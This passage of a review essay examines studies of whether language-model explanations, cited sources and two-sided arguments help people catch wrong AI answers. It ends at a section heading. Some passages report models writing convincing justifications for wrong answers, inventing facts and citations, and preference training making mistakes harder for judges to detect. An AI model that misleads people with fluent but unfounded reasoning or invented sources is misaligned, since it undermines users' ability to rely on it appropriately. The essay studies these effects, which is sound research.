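Fok and Weld treat verification as the only way an explanation can help. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) dispute this in *Explanations are a Means to an End*. They start from an ideal decision-maker who uses all the information in a case perfectly. An explanation computed from the case and the AI's answer gives this person no new information, just as a highlighted path adds nothing for someone who can see the whole maze at once. Real people miss things, so an explanation might help them by drawing attention to something important in the case, even if it doesn't let them confirm the answer.

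Their clearest evidence is a reanalysis of the fake hotel reviews from an earlier study. Compared with a recommendation alone, highlighted words raised accuracy by 10 points and examples of similar reviews raised it by 8. Neither lets a reader verify that a review is fake. Randomly highlighted words also raised accuracy, by 7 points, and they can't have directed anyone to useful evidence. They may have made people accept more of the AI's recommendations, right or wrong, which was enough to raise accuracy in that task. The difference in accuracy between real and random highlights is small, and their intervals overlap.

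Their objection is stronger in principle than this example. A warning that an AI is unreliable on a certain kind of case doesn't verify any answer, but it could prompt people to use their own knowledge. The confidence scores in the study by Bansal and colleagues worked somewhat like this. Fok and Weld could reply that a confidence score doesn't explain the answer, which would preserve their claim but narrow it.

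Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, point out that the maze research didn't record what people would have decided without advice. They tested 274 participants with explanations based on important features, similar examples or both. None improved reliance compared with advice alone. Participants relied more on wrong recommendations when the explanations included examples, even though the examples seemed to make the AI's predictions easier to interpret. This counts against the idea that an explanation reduces overreliance simply by being easy to understand. The highlighted path in the maze research was easy to understand, but it also contained the evidence that the answer was wrong.

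Explanations showed no clear benefit in a study of mathematics, which ought to be the closest thing to a maze outside the laboratory because readers can check a written solution step by step. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, asked 19 undergraduates to judge whether a language model's answers to competition problems were correct. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% of the time when they also saw the model's working. With about 150 judgments of each kind, the difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign of the large benefit that the maze results might suggest.

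The students had passed a mathematics test and could evidently judge most answers unaided, so the working may have helped them little. When Zhu and colleagues gave the same problems to language models that had to judge without reasoning first, the models' accuracy rose from 55.0% with the answer alone to 84.8% with the working. This resembles the difference between easy and hard mazes, where the explanation helped people who would have struggled without it, although the behaviour of language models is weak evidence about people.

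Zhu and colleagues also found that training a model to produce responses people prefer could make its mistakes harder to spot. They looked at wrong answers to school-level arithmetic problems that the judges, which were also language models, had failed to catch from the answer alone. When the judges read the working too, they caught 71.7% of these if the model was at an earlier stage of training and 60.2% if it had been through the preference training. The researchers suggest that more fluent writing hides the cues that would reveal a mistake.

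Rewriting the solutions in a clearer style didn't help the judges. Comparing each solution with other attempts by the same model, and rewriting it to bring out the inconsistencies, did help on mathematics. Like the blue path, this adds something that the original explanation didn't contain, but it doesn't require anyone to know the right answer in advance.

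## Factual questions: a language model's explanation against its sources

A person can check a highlighted path against the maze because everything needed is on the screen. But someone who doesn't know how many moons Neptune has can't work it out from the question, and a language model's explanation mostly adds facts that the reader doesn't know either. Checking those facts requires evidence that doesn't come from the model. If Fok and Weld are right, such evidence should help more than the explanation does, as long as checking it doesn't take so much effort that people skip it. Two experiments directly compared explanations with outside evidence.

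### Claims written to fool people

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 paid participants, recruited through the website Prolific, to judge whether claims were true or false. The claims came from FoolMeTwice, a dataset whose contributors based them on Wikipedia articles and tried to make them as misleading as possible. One true claim is that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. The researchers drew 200 claims, half of them true, and gave each person 20.

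Each person worked under one of five conditions, with 16 people in each:

- The claim alone.
- The claim with ten paragraphs from Wikipedia, which a search model had picked as the most relevant. The screen showed the first in full, and people could click to open the others.
- The claim with a one-sided explanation, a short paragraph in which ChatGPT gave its verdict and its reasons.
- Both the paragraphs and the explanation, with citations linking the two.
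- A two-sided explanation, with ChatGPT's case for the claim being true next to its case for it being false, and no overall verdict.

The ChatGPT model tested was GPT-3.5 from the summer of 2023, which is now several generations old. It wrote its explanations from the same ten paragraphs that some participants saw. Its verdicts were right on 78% of the claims with those paragraphs and 59.5% without them.

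| What people saw | Accuracy, all claims | Accuracy where ChatGPT was right | Accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 59% | 61% | 49% | chart only |
| Passages | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| One-sided explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Passages and explanation | about 77% | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |
| Two-sided explanation | about 69% | 73% | 56% | chart only |

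The two approximate figures are calculated from the columns to their right. The same calculation gives 76% for the one-sided explanation, which is 2 points too high, so the approximate figures may be off by about that much.

Explanations and passages raised accuracy by almost the same amount, and people with explanations took less than half as long. But people with explanations also made more of the same errors as ChatGPT, which weakens the case for explanations. When ChatGPT's verdict was wrong, people who read its explanation were right only 35% of the time, so they accepted 65% of the wrong verdicts. People who read the passages, and never saw the verdict, gave the same wrong answer as ChatGPT on 46% of those claims.

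The passages also seem to have helped people tell true claims from false ones better than the explanation did. People who saw the passages agreed with ChatGPT 33 points more often when it was right than when it was wrong, compared with 22 points for people who saw the explanation. The gap was 10 points for people who saw only the claim, which suggests that the claims ChatGPT got wrong were a little harder for people too. With 16 people in each group, the 11-point difference between the passages and the explanation could easily be chance.

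Whether the explanation or the passages help people more depends on how often the model is right. Compared with the passages, the explanation raised accuracy by 8 points on claims where the model was right and lowered it by 19 where it was wrong. At those rates, the two would lead to equal accuracy if the model were right about 70% of the time. If it were right 95% of the time and people behaved the same way, accuracy would be almost 7 points higher with the explanation, which would also still be faster to read. But people would still accept about two-thirds of the model's remaining errors.

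### How firm the numbers are

Each person saw only four or five wrong verdicts, so each figure in the "wrong" column rests on about 70 decisions. Si and colleagues describe the 35% for explanations as significantly lower than the 49% for people working unaided. But the spread of individual scores implies a margin of error of about 17 points on that 14-point difference, so it could be due to chance. The 19-point difference between explanations and passages is just large enough to distinguish from chance.

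The paper's introduction also says that adding passages to the explanation significantly reduced overreliance, but in the results section the improvement from 35% to 43% is not significant (p = .15). Two-sided explanations did significantly better than one-sided ones on these claims (56% against 35%).

The explanation group saw ChatGPT's verdict and reasons together, and no group saw the verdict alone, so we can't tell how many people in the explanation group would have accepted a bare "true" or "false". The results show that when the verdict is wrong, a verdict with reasons is a worse guide than the underlying text, but they don't show that the reasons caused the difference.

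### Reading both, and reading both sides

People shown both the explanation and the passages took as long as people shown only the passages, and they still accepted 57% of the wrong verdicts, compared with 65% for the explanation alone. This suggests that they didn't generally use the explanation as a summary and the passages as a check. In 63.5% of the cases where they overruled a wrong verdict, they said they had relied on the passages. So the passages helped the people who used them, but the verdict seems to have led others towards the wrong answer. Accuracy on claims with wrong verdicts was 11 points lower than with the passages alone, although Si and colleagues don't report a test of that difference.

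The two-sided display omitted the verdict. Accuracy rose by 21 points where ChatGPT had been wrong and fell by 14 points where it had been right. Because ChatGPT was usually right, overall accuracy was lower than with one-sided explanations. People had to choose between two fluent arguments by the same model, one of which might contain an invented fact. For example, one false claim was that Joe Torre ranked third among baseball managers for career wins. The refutation gave his correct rank, fifth, but the supporting argument repeated that he ranked third and attributed this to Wikipedia. A reader can't tell from the two paragraphs alone which rank the Wikipedia article gives.

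Participants most often chose the side that seemed more convincing (42% of their stated reasons). In another 27% of cases, the model failed to argue for the side it was assigned, so both sides agreed. That agreement helped participants, but it depended on the model doing the task badly. The 2026 experiments on exam questions also tested two-sided explanations, with much stronger models.

### Links under the answer

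The passages in this experiment were already on the screen, but chatbots usually give links that people have to decide whether to open. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested links with 308 adults in the United States and included the recommendation-only condition that the previous experiment lacked.

Participants answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. For each one they saw a response from "Theta", which the researchers introduced as a prototype similar to ChatGPT. It was in fact a simulated AI, whose responses the researchers had prepared in advance with ChatGPT and the AI search engine Perplexity. The experiment crossed three factors, so that each person saw all eight combinations once:

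- The answer was right or wrong.
- It came with a written explanation or without one.
- It came with three clickable sources or without any.

Theta was therefore right half the time, but the researchers didn't tell participants this and gave them no feedback. They allowed participants to open the sources but asked them not to search the web.

The researchers wanted hard questions, so they wrote 32, tried them on 50 people who had no help, and kept the 12 that fewer than half answered correctly. This selection makes the table below look odd, because the wrong answer to most of these questions sounds more plausible than the correct one.

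| What came with Theta's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 points | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 points | 51.5% |

When people saw only the model's answer, they accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. The effect of each feature has to be judged against that baseline.

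Averaged over the versions with and without sources, explanations raised acceptance of right answers by about 9 points and of wrong answers by about 7. A rough calculation that treats every response as independent gives a margin of error of about 5 points for the second figure, so the rise in overreliance is probably real. This is firmer evidence than Bansal and colleagues gave for their claim about reviews and law-school questions, because they provided only a chart and no statistical test, while Kim and colleagues report the acceptance rates. The evidence is weaker for explanations without sources, which raised overreliance by only 4.6 points.

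People's ratings fit the same account. On a seven-point scale, they rated how well a response justified its answer at 5.52 when it explained a right answer and 5.51 when it explained a wrong one.

Unlike explanations, sources affected right and wrong answers differently. When there was no explanation, they raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 10. The difference between those two effects was statistically significant (p = .002), although the rise for right answers could be due to chance when taken alone. Kim and colleagues conclude that sources increase appropriate reliance and reduce overreliance. The direction of the effects supports this, but people with sources still accepted 68% of the wrong answers, and their accuracy was 52.6%, little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

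Adding an explanation to the sources raised acceptance of wrong answers from 68.2% to 76.9%, close to the rate for an answer with neither. People were also slightly less likely to open a source when the response included an explanation, though the difference was only marginally significant (p = .086). A product team might still prefer to show both, because the explanation also raised acceptance of right answers by 6.5 points. Overall accuracy would therefore be higher with both whenever the model was right more than about 57% of the time. Participants also rated responses with both as better justified.

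### Explanations that contradict themselves

Some of Theta's explanations contained contradictions that showed the answer was wrong. In the wrong response about Brazil, the answer was that more than two-thirds of South Americans live there, but the populations given were 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. In another, the answer was that skin contains a higher percentage of water than lungs, but the figures given were 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. Kim and colleagues found such contradictions in 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers and in none of the explanations for right ones.

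A contradiction is easy to check because the reader doesn't need to know anything about the subject. Contradictions did help people reject wrong answers. People accepted 83.3% of wrong answers when the explanation was consistent and 69.7% when it contradicted itself (p = .002). But they still accepted most of the wrong answers that the explanation's own figures disproved.

According to the paper's introduction, people also relied less on contradictory explanations than on answers with no explanation. The rate for unexplained wrong answers was 73.2%, only 3.5 points higher, and chance could easily produce a difference that small. On these figures, a visible contradiction roughly cancelled the persuasive effect of the explanation. The researchers also didn't choose which explanations would contain contradictions, so the comparison is between three questions and nine others, which may have differed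 in how tempting the wrong answer was.

People in the fact-checking experiment also caught errors mainly by noticing that ChatGPT contradicted itself. When participants who saw only ChatGPT's explanation overruled a wrong verdict, they cited a contradiction in 41% of cases. For one true claim, about where the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died and was buried, ChatGPT said the claim was false and then listed facts that confirmed it.

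Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect contradictions and highlight them, much as the blue path marked the AI's mistake in the maze experiment. Without such software, contradictions are a useful cue only to the extent that the model defends its mistakes badly. If a model wrote a consistent case for a wrong answer, readers would have no contradiction to notice, and work by Zhu and colleagues on preference training suggests that some training methods make this more likely.

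### How sure people are that the model is right

An explanation can also mislead people about how much to trust the model in general. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024, later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a model's answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

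In the first experiment, 122 people saw the models' default explanations and generally overestimated how often the models were right. The researchers had picked questions from across the range of model confidence, including many that the models were unsure about, so the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them. Someone with a realistic view of a model's usual accuracy would probably have overestimated it here too, so the size of the overestimate is weak evidence of how much people overestimate models in everyday use.

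How well people told right answers from wrong ones is more informative. The researchers paired right and wrong answers at random and measured how often a person had given the right one a higher probability. Guessing would score 50%, and people scored 59% to 60% with all three models. The models' internal confidence, the probability they assigned to their own answers, scored 75% to 78%. The models' probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but people didn't get this information from the explanations.

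A second experiment, with 179 people, varied how long the explanations were and how certain they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer but no better at spotting wrong answers. People scored 54% at this with long explanations and 57% with responses that gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". These short responses are close to a recommendation-only condition, so the added confidence came from the reasons themselves.

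People paid attention to the phrases about certainty. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at ratings where the phrase happened to match the model's internal confidence, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and their estimates were closer to the truth. The study does not show that a live system would have the same effect, because the researchers selected the matching cases afterwards.

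Even then, people's own answers to the exam questions didn't become more accurate. Most of them didn't know the subject, and they gave the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When their answer differed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Bansal and colleagues found that a confidence score raised accuracy on reviews, but anybody can judge a review by reading it. A warning that a physics answer is doubtful doesn't tell someone who knows no physics what the right answer is.

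### Why a source can expose an error

A source can supply the right answer as well as a reason for doubt. A language model usually writes its explanation after it has given an answer, and Steyvers and colleagues suspect that the model then produces whatever text best fits that answer. In Theta's case this was deliberate, because the researchers had asked ChatGPT to say why a given answer was correct. The explanation therefore supports the answer whether or not the answer is true, as the supporting argument about Joe Torre did. Wikipedia's sentence about his ranking stays the same whichever verdict the model gives. Readers can use it to check the verdict because it can conflict with a wrong answer but not with a right one.

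The time people took fits this account. Without an explanation, people spent about 11 seconds longer on right answers when they had sources and 30 seconds longer on wrong ones, perhaps because they were trying to resolve a conflict. Forty-five participants wrote that they had gone against Theta when the sources contradicted it. In the fact-checking experiment, by contrast, people who read ChatGPT's explanations spent about as long on wrong verdicts as on right ones.

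In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source, and people opened at least one in only about a quarter of the cases where Theta provided any. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, therefore suggests that the benefit of sources may have come from the credibility of the websites and not from their content. That would explain why sources made people more confident, but it doesn't easily explain why people accepted fewer wrong answers, since a link to a credible website should make a wrong answer more believable.

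The acceptance rates for wrong answers allow a rough split:

| Wrong answers from Theta | Accepted |
|---|---|
| No sources provided | 80.5% |
| Sources provided, none opened | 75.8% |
| Sources provided, at least one opened | 63.0% |

Sources lowered the acceptance of wrong answers by about 8 points overall. If the people who opened a source would otherwise have behaved like everyone else, slightly more than half of that drop came from the quarter of cases in which someone opened one. But people chose whether to click, and those who did may already have been more careful or more doubtful, so the figures can't show how much of the drop came from reading the sources.

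People who opened a source still accepted 63% of the wrong answers, even though the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. One likely reason is that a link leads to a whole web page, and the reader still has to find the sentence that matters. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) supports this. Participants checked AI-generated answers about documents using the full document, passages from it picked out by a search tool, or a language model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer. They did about as well with the passages as with the full document, in less time. The model's explanation was also quick to use, but people relied on it too much and were less accurate, and long answers made this worse.

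### When sources fail

People are unlikely to check more often outside an experiment, when nobody is paying them to answer correctly. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) studied how people used the references in several chatbots. On every platform, people hovered over or clicked on fewer than a quarter of the references. ChatGPT had the highest rates, about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Satisfaction was still high, even for systems whose references were less accurate.

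How the evidence appears on the page may change this. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), a paper on ways of marking which parts of a chatbot's response are reliable, reports earlier findings that people engage more with evidence they can open in place, such as from a dropdown button, than with evidence elsewhere. It also warns that chatbots sometimes misrepresent or invent the sources they cite. Kim and colleagues avoided this problem by using only real and relevant sources, so their results are close to the best case. They suspect that irrelevant or broken links would not help and could even do harm by making a response look better supported than it is.

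Some evidence suggests that people notice bad citations. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), people trusted answers with one citation more than answers with none, but five citations didn't increase trust further. They trusted answers with randomly chosen citations significantly less than answers with valid ones. Random citations are easy to spot, though, because they usually have nothing to do with the question. A source on the right topic that doesn't support the answer would be much harder to catch without reading it.

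That harder case came up in a study of doctors working with a language model, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026). Its findings suggest that a citation can lead doctors to rely on a recommendation whether or not the source supports it, even when the recommendation is wrong. The evidence is weak because wrong recommendations were rare and the researchers rated how well each citation supported the advice instead of varying that support. They propose an experiment that pairs right and wrong recommendations with sources that support them, contradict them or only share their topic, and that includes a group that sees no citations.

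In the fact-checking experiment, some people who had both the passages and a correct verdict from ChatGPT still got the claim wrong. In 38% of those cases they had misread the evidence, and in another 29% they didn't have enough evidence and had to guess. One participant accepted a false claim that the Bee Gees had gone on tour eleven times, despite finding only a couple of tours mentioned in the passages. ChatGPT's correct verdict was that the evidence didn't support the claim.

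A bad search can also make both the reader and the model less accurate. The ten passages contained all the necessary evidence for 81.5% of the claims. ChatGPT was right on 80.4% of those and 67.6% of the rest, and people were also less accurate on the rest. When the model's mistake comes from a bad search, showing people the results of that search won't reveal it. But by these figures, the passages contained the full evidence for around 32 of the 44 claims ChatGPT got wrong. A careful reader could have caught those mistakes by spending two and a half minutes instead of one.

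Showing people which claims lack support may lower their trust in a model without leading them to edit its text more. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that splits a model's answer about scientific papers into separate claims and shows which claims the papers support, which they don't, and what the answer leaves out. Twenty-six researchers used it to edit text written by a language model, and also did a similar task with ordinary citations. They trusted the model significantly less after using the tool, but they changed its text no more than they did with ordinary citations. Martin-Boyle and colleagues attribute this to the effort of the task and the study's time limits, and participants found the extra information cluttered. The amount of editing is a crude measure, since text that was already right needed no changes. Still, even researchers checking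 claims in scholarly papers did not do more of the work themselves when they trusted the model less.

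## Exam questions with language model explanations: two experiments from 2026

A trained person can solve an exam problem in mathematics or physics from the question alone, whereas checking a claim about Neptune requires evidence from outside the model. Most readers don't have that training, so the model's reasoning may be the only help they get. Some chatbots now show the reasoning trace, and others show a summary of it or a justification that the model wrote afterwards.

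Researchers concluded from a May 2026 experiment that traces and justifications are "persuasive but not informative". Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration*, found that on law-school questions, ChatGPT-5's explanations helped people both follow right answers and correct wrong ones. The two sets of results are more similar than these conclusions suggest.

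### Judging answers to problems few people can solve

The May experiment used hard physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from JEE-Bench, a test set based on the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. The researchers recruited people on Prolific who weren't experts in the subjects. Each person saw eight problems with a language model's answers and judged whether each answer was correct. Four of the eight answers were wrong. Participants earned $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgment.

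The researchers randomly assigned people to one of five displays, with 24 or 25 people in each group:

- The answer alone.
- The answer with the model's full reasoning trace.
- The answer with a summary of the trace, in under 250 words, by a separate model.
- The answer with a one-sided explanation, for which the researchers asked a model to explain why the answer was correct.
- The answer with a two-sided explanation, for which they asked a model for reasons why the answer might be correct and reasons why it might be incorrect.

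One problem is to evaluate the integral of x² cos x / (1 + eˣ) between −π/2 and π/2. The model's answer, π²/4 − 2, is correct. The trace is many paragraphs long, and in several of them the model goes back over its steps. The summary is a few sentences long and skips the main calculation. The two-sided explanation gives a short derivation, then lists possible mistakes, such as a sign error that would change the answer to π²/4 + 2. The model made none of these mistakes, but a reader who doesn't know calculus can't tell.

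In the table, the gap and the accuracy follow from the two acceptance rates.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6 points | 53.1% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21 points | 60.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15 points | 57.5% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16 points | 58.0% |
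| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 21 points | 60.4% |

Because half of the answers were wrong, accuracy equals 50% plus half the gap between how often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones. It can rise only if people get better at telling the two apart. All four groups that saw explanations did better than the group that saw only the answer.

### Did the explanations persuade people of wrong answers?

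The researchers conclude that traces and one-sided explanations made people accept the model's answers whether or not they were right. The table supports this for right answers but not for wrong ones. People who read the trace accepted right answers about 15 points more often than people who saw only the answer, but they accepted wrong answers equally often. The one-sided explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong answers by 4. The summary raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 3.

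Together, the three groups whose explanations supported only the model's answer accepted 71.7% of right answers and 54.3% of wrong ones. Compared with showing the answer alone, acceptance was 11 percentage points higher for right answers and unchanged for wrong ones.

The experiment was too small to detect a moderate rise in overreliance, so this result doesn't show that the explanations were harmless. Each group made about 100 judgments about wrong answers, which gives a standard error of about 7 points for the difference between two groups. Two groups would have to differ by about 14 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Even when the three groups are pooled, the margin of error is about 11 points. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, explanations of factual answers raised acceptance of wrong ones by about 7 points, and a rise of that size could easily have gone undetected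 here.

These calculations treat every judgment as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Each person judged four wrong answers, two of which were the same for everyone. If one of those two had an especially convincing trace, it would affect a quarter of the group's data on wrong answers.

The rise in acceptance of right answers is only slightly better established. For the trace and the one-sided explanation, it is a little over two standard errors, again treating the judgments as independent. The claim about persuasion depends on whether a trace or a one-sided explanation raised acceptance above the level for the answer alone. The paper's regression doesn't test this, because it compares every other group with the two-sided group.

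### Arguments for and against

The paper's other main claim is that only the two-sided explanation improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. But the gap was also 21 points with the trace, and accuracy was nearly identical (60.5% and 60.4%). The researchers also say that only the two-sided explanation led people to both accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones than the answer alone did. The summary did both too, by smaller amounts.

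The two-sided explanation did have the lowest overreliance. Its readers accepted 110 of the 192 answers they saw, the same number as people who saw only the answer. The whole improvement was that they accepted seven more right answers (65 instead of 58) and seven fewer wrong ones (45 instead of 52). If the difference is real, the arguments against the answer didn't simply make people more sceptical.

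The accuracy difference between the two groups is significant in one of the paper's analyses but not in the other. A simple comparison gives a difference of 7.3 points, with an interval that includes zero, from 2.6 points worse to 17.0 points better. The difference is significant (p = .032) in a regression that allows for differences between people and between problems. In the same regression, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.73 times as high with a one-sided explanation as with a two-sided one, with an interval from 1.11 to 2.70.

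That interval is narrower than it should be. Treating the roughly 100 judgments in each group as independent gives an odds ratio of about 1.6 and an interval from 0.9 to 2.8. Allowing for repeated judgments and differences between problems normally widens the interval around an odds ratio, though it can make an effect easier to detect. The two-sided explanation is therefore promising, but the experiment was small, and the explanation's advantage over the one-sided version may be smaller than the regression suggests.

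It is also unclear how the arguments against an answer might have helped. The researchers compare the display to peer review, in which an editor weighs a paper's strengths and weaknesses. Reviewers of a good paper don't have to invent weaknesses, but here the model had to give reasons to doubt every answer, right or wrong. In the integral problem, these were generic slips that anyone might make. The display would help only if the doubts about wrong answers were more specific or convincing than the doubts about right ones, and if readers who couldn't solve the problem noticed the difference.

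Another approach is to show the opposing case only to people who seem too trusting. In *Adjust for Trust*, laypeople answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses saw supporting explanations when their trust was low and counter-explanations when it was high. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved decision accuracy by up to 20%. The approach requires measuring a person's trust in the system at that moment, but it avoids raising doubts in someone who is already too sceptical.

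### What "false trust" measures

The May experiment's main measure is what the researchers call false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It counts the same mistakes as overreliance but divides them by the number of accepted answers instead of the number of wrong answers.

The answer-only group accepted 58 right answers and 52 wrong ones, so its false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was 47.3% (52 of 110). The trace group accepted 75 right answers and 54 wrong ones, so its false trust was 41.9% (54 of 129). Overreliance was 54% in both groups. The trace group's false trust was lower only because it accepted more right answers.

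By this measure, every explanation did better than no explanation. False trust was 43.6% with the summary, 43.9% with the one-sided explanation and 40.9% with the two-sided one. These results are hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that traces, summaries and one-sided explanations create false trust, although the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

The measure can also favour a person who accepts more wrong answers. Suppose half of the answers are wrong. One person accepts 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, so a third of the answers they accept are wrong. Another person accepts 20% of both, so half of the answers they accept are wrong. The second person accepts half as many wrong answers but has more false trust, because they also reject most of the right ones.

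False trust also depends on how accurate the AI is. If the model had been right 90% of the time and the answer-only group had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates, false trust would have dropped from 47% to about 9%, even though people would have been no better at catching errors. False trust is useful for deciding how far to rely on an answer that somebody has already approved, but it is a poor measure of how well an explanation exposes mistakes. Overreliance and the acceptance of right answers are better measures of that, and the researchers report both under other names.

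### People who said they could solve the problem

Before showing each answer, the researchers asked participants whether they knew the solution immediately, might solve the problem with more time, or couldn't solve it. The table gives accuracy, with false trust in brackets.

| What people saw with the answer | Knew the solution | Might solve it with time | Couldn't solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80.0% (29.2%) | 47.4% (51.0%) | 46.7% (54.3%) |
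| Reasoning trace | 63.6% (33.3%) | 61.7% (41.3%) | 58.9% (43.9%) |
| Summary of the trace | 79.2% (21.4%) | 51.8% (44.9%) | 57.0% (48.1%) |
| One-sided explanation | 76.9% (33.3%) | 61.0% (37.3%) | 51.2% (53.6%) |
| Two-sided explanation | 61.5% (28.6%) | 64.0% (35.7%) | 56.7% (45.9%) |

The researchers reasonably conclude that people who know the solution need an explanation less, but the column for these people contains little data. The percentages imply about 35 judgments for the answer alone and between 11 and 24 for each of the other displays. The two-sided explanation's 61.5%, for example, appears to be 8 correct judgments out of 13. The apparent harm from traces and two-sided explanations in this column could easily be due to chance.

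The other two columns contain most of the data and are more favourable to explanations than the paper's overall conclusion. People who didn't already know the solution were right about 47% of the time when they saw only the answer, slightly worse than a coin toss, and about 60% of the time when they also saw a trace or a two-sided explanation. Participants described their familiarity before they saw the AI's answer, so the explanation can't have influenced which column they were in.

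The answer-only group also happened to include more people who knew the solutions. By the same calculation, its members said they knew the solution for about 18% of the problems, compared with 6% to 12% in the other groups. This improved the group's overall results, so the overall comparison may understate how much the explanations helped.

The researchers single out the summary as a risk for people who might solve the problem with more time, because its readers had the lowest accuracy and the highest false trust of the groups that saw explanations. They suggest that a short explanation makes a wrong answer easy to believe. But people who saw only the answer did slightly worse on both measures, so the data don't show that the summary was worse than no explanation.

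### Which explanations felt helpful

After each judgment, participants said whether the text had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of one-sided explanations, 72.4% of two-sided ones, 64.0% of summaries and 56.5% of traces. Yet the trace is the only one of the four that the model wrote while solving the problem. The one-sided explanation came from a model that was given only the problem and the answer to defend.

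The ratings of traces had a striking relation to people's judgments. The rates below are worked out from the percentages the paper reports.

| Reasoning traces | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Person found the trace helpful | 89% | 84% |
| Person did not find it helpful | 53% | 22% |

When people found a trace helpful, they accepted nearly every answer, right or wrong. When they didn't, they accepted right answers about 30 percentage points more often than wrong ones. The researchers conclude that people get worse at noticing errors as explanations become more convincing. But people rated the trace after judging the answer, so someone who had just rejected an answer may have been less inclined to call its reasoning helpful.

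The pattern suggests how a trace might help someone who can't check the mathematics. When a model has trouble with a problem, its trace may be long, confused or inconclusive, and a reader can notice this without understanding each step. More than half of the answers that came with the unhelpful traces were wrong. This cue would disappear if models learned to write tidy traces for wrong answers, and a summary by another model may already remove some of it. Readers of the summary accepted fewer right answers than readers of the trace, but the groups are too small to show that the summaries left out something useful.

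### ChatGPT-5 on law-school questions

Cohen and colleagues tested explanations on a task that people without special training can do. They gave 80 people ten questions from the LSAT, the exam that Bansal and colleagues used in 2021. ChatGPT-5 recommended an answer to each question. The researchers had chosen six questions that it got right and four that it got wrong. Participants earned 10 Israeli shekels for each correct answer, with a minimum payment of 20 shekels.

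The researchers randomly assigned 20 people to each of four displays. Everyone saw the recommendation. One group saw nothing else, a second also saw ChatGPT-5's explanation, a third saw an explanation from the 2021 study, and a fourth saw the percentage probability that ChatGPT-5 gave to each answer.

| What people saw with the recommendation | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations corrected | Team accuracy |
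|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Explanation from the 2021 study | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability of each answer | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

ChatGPT-5's explanations raised accuracy by 24 points compared with the recommendation alone. People with these explanations were also more accurate than ChatGPT-5, which was right on 60% of the questions, while the other three groups were all less accurate than the AI. The experiment can't show complementary performance because nobody worked alone.

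The middle column shows how often people rejected a wrong recommendation and then chose the right answer, which Cohen and colleagues call recovery. Each question had four options, so someone who failed to recover may still have rejected the AI's answer and picked another wrong one. The figures therefore show only that overreliance was at most 52.5% with ChatGPT-5's explanations and at most 72.5% with the recommendation alone. Overreliance could have been the same in both groups if the explanations mainly helped people who had already rejected the AI's answer to find the right one.

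The increase in recovery is probably real, but it isn't certain. Each group made 80 decisions about wrong recommendations, so the 20-point increase would have a margin of error of about 15 points even if the decisions were independent. The margin is probably wider, because all 80 decisions concerned the same four questions. The paper reports a highly significant difference in recovery between the four displays, but it gives the same test statistic for recovery and for accuracy. Two different measures are very unlikely to produce identical statistics, so one of the figures is probably an error. The paper's separate comparisons between displays favour ChatGPT-5's explanations over each of the alternatives, but they are for accuracy, not recovery.

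The probabilities didn't help. ChatGPT-5 stated them itself, and the researchers didn't adjust them to match how often it was right. In an earlier version of the paper, they note that ChatGPT-5 often gave its chosen answer a very high probability whether or not the answer was correct. Readers could therefore learn less from these probabilities about which answers to doubt than from the corrected confidence scores on the 2021 reviews.

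### What ChatGPT-5 wrote about its wrong answers

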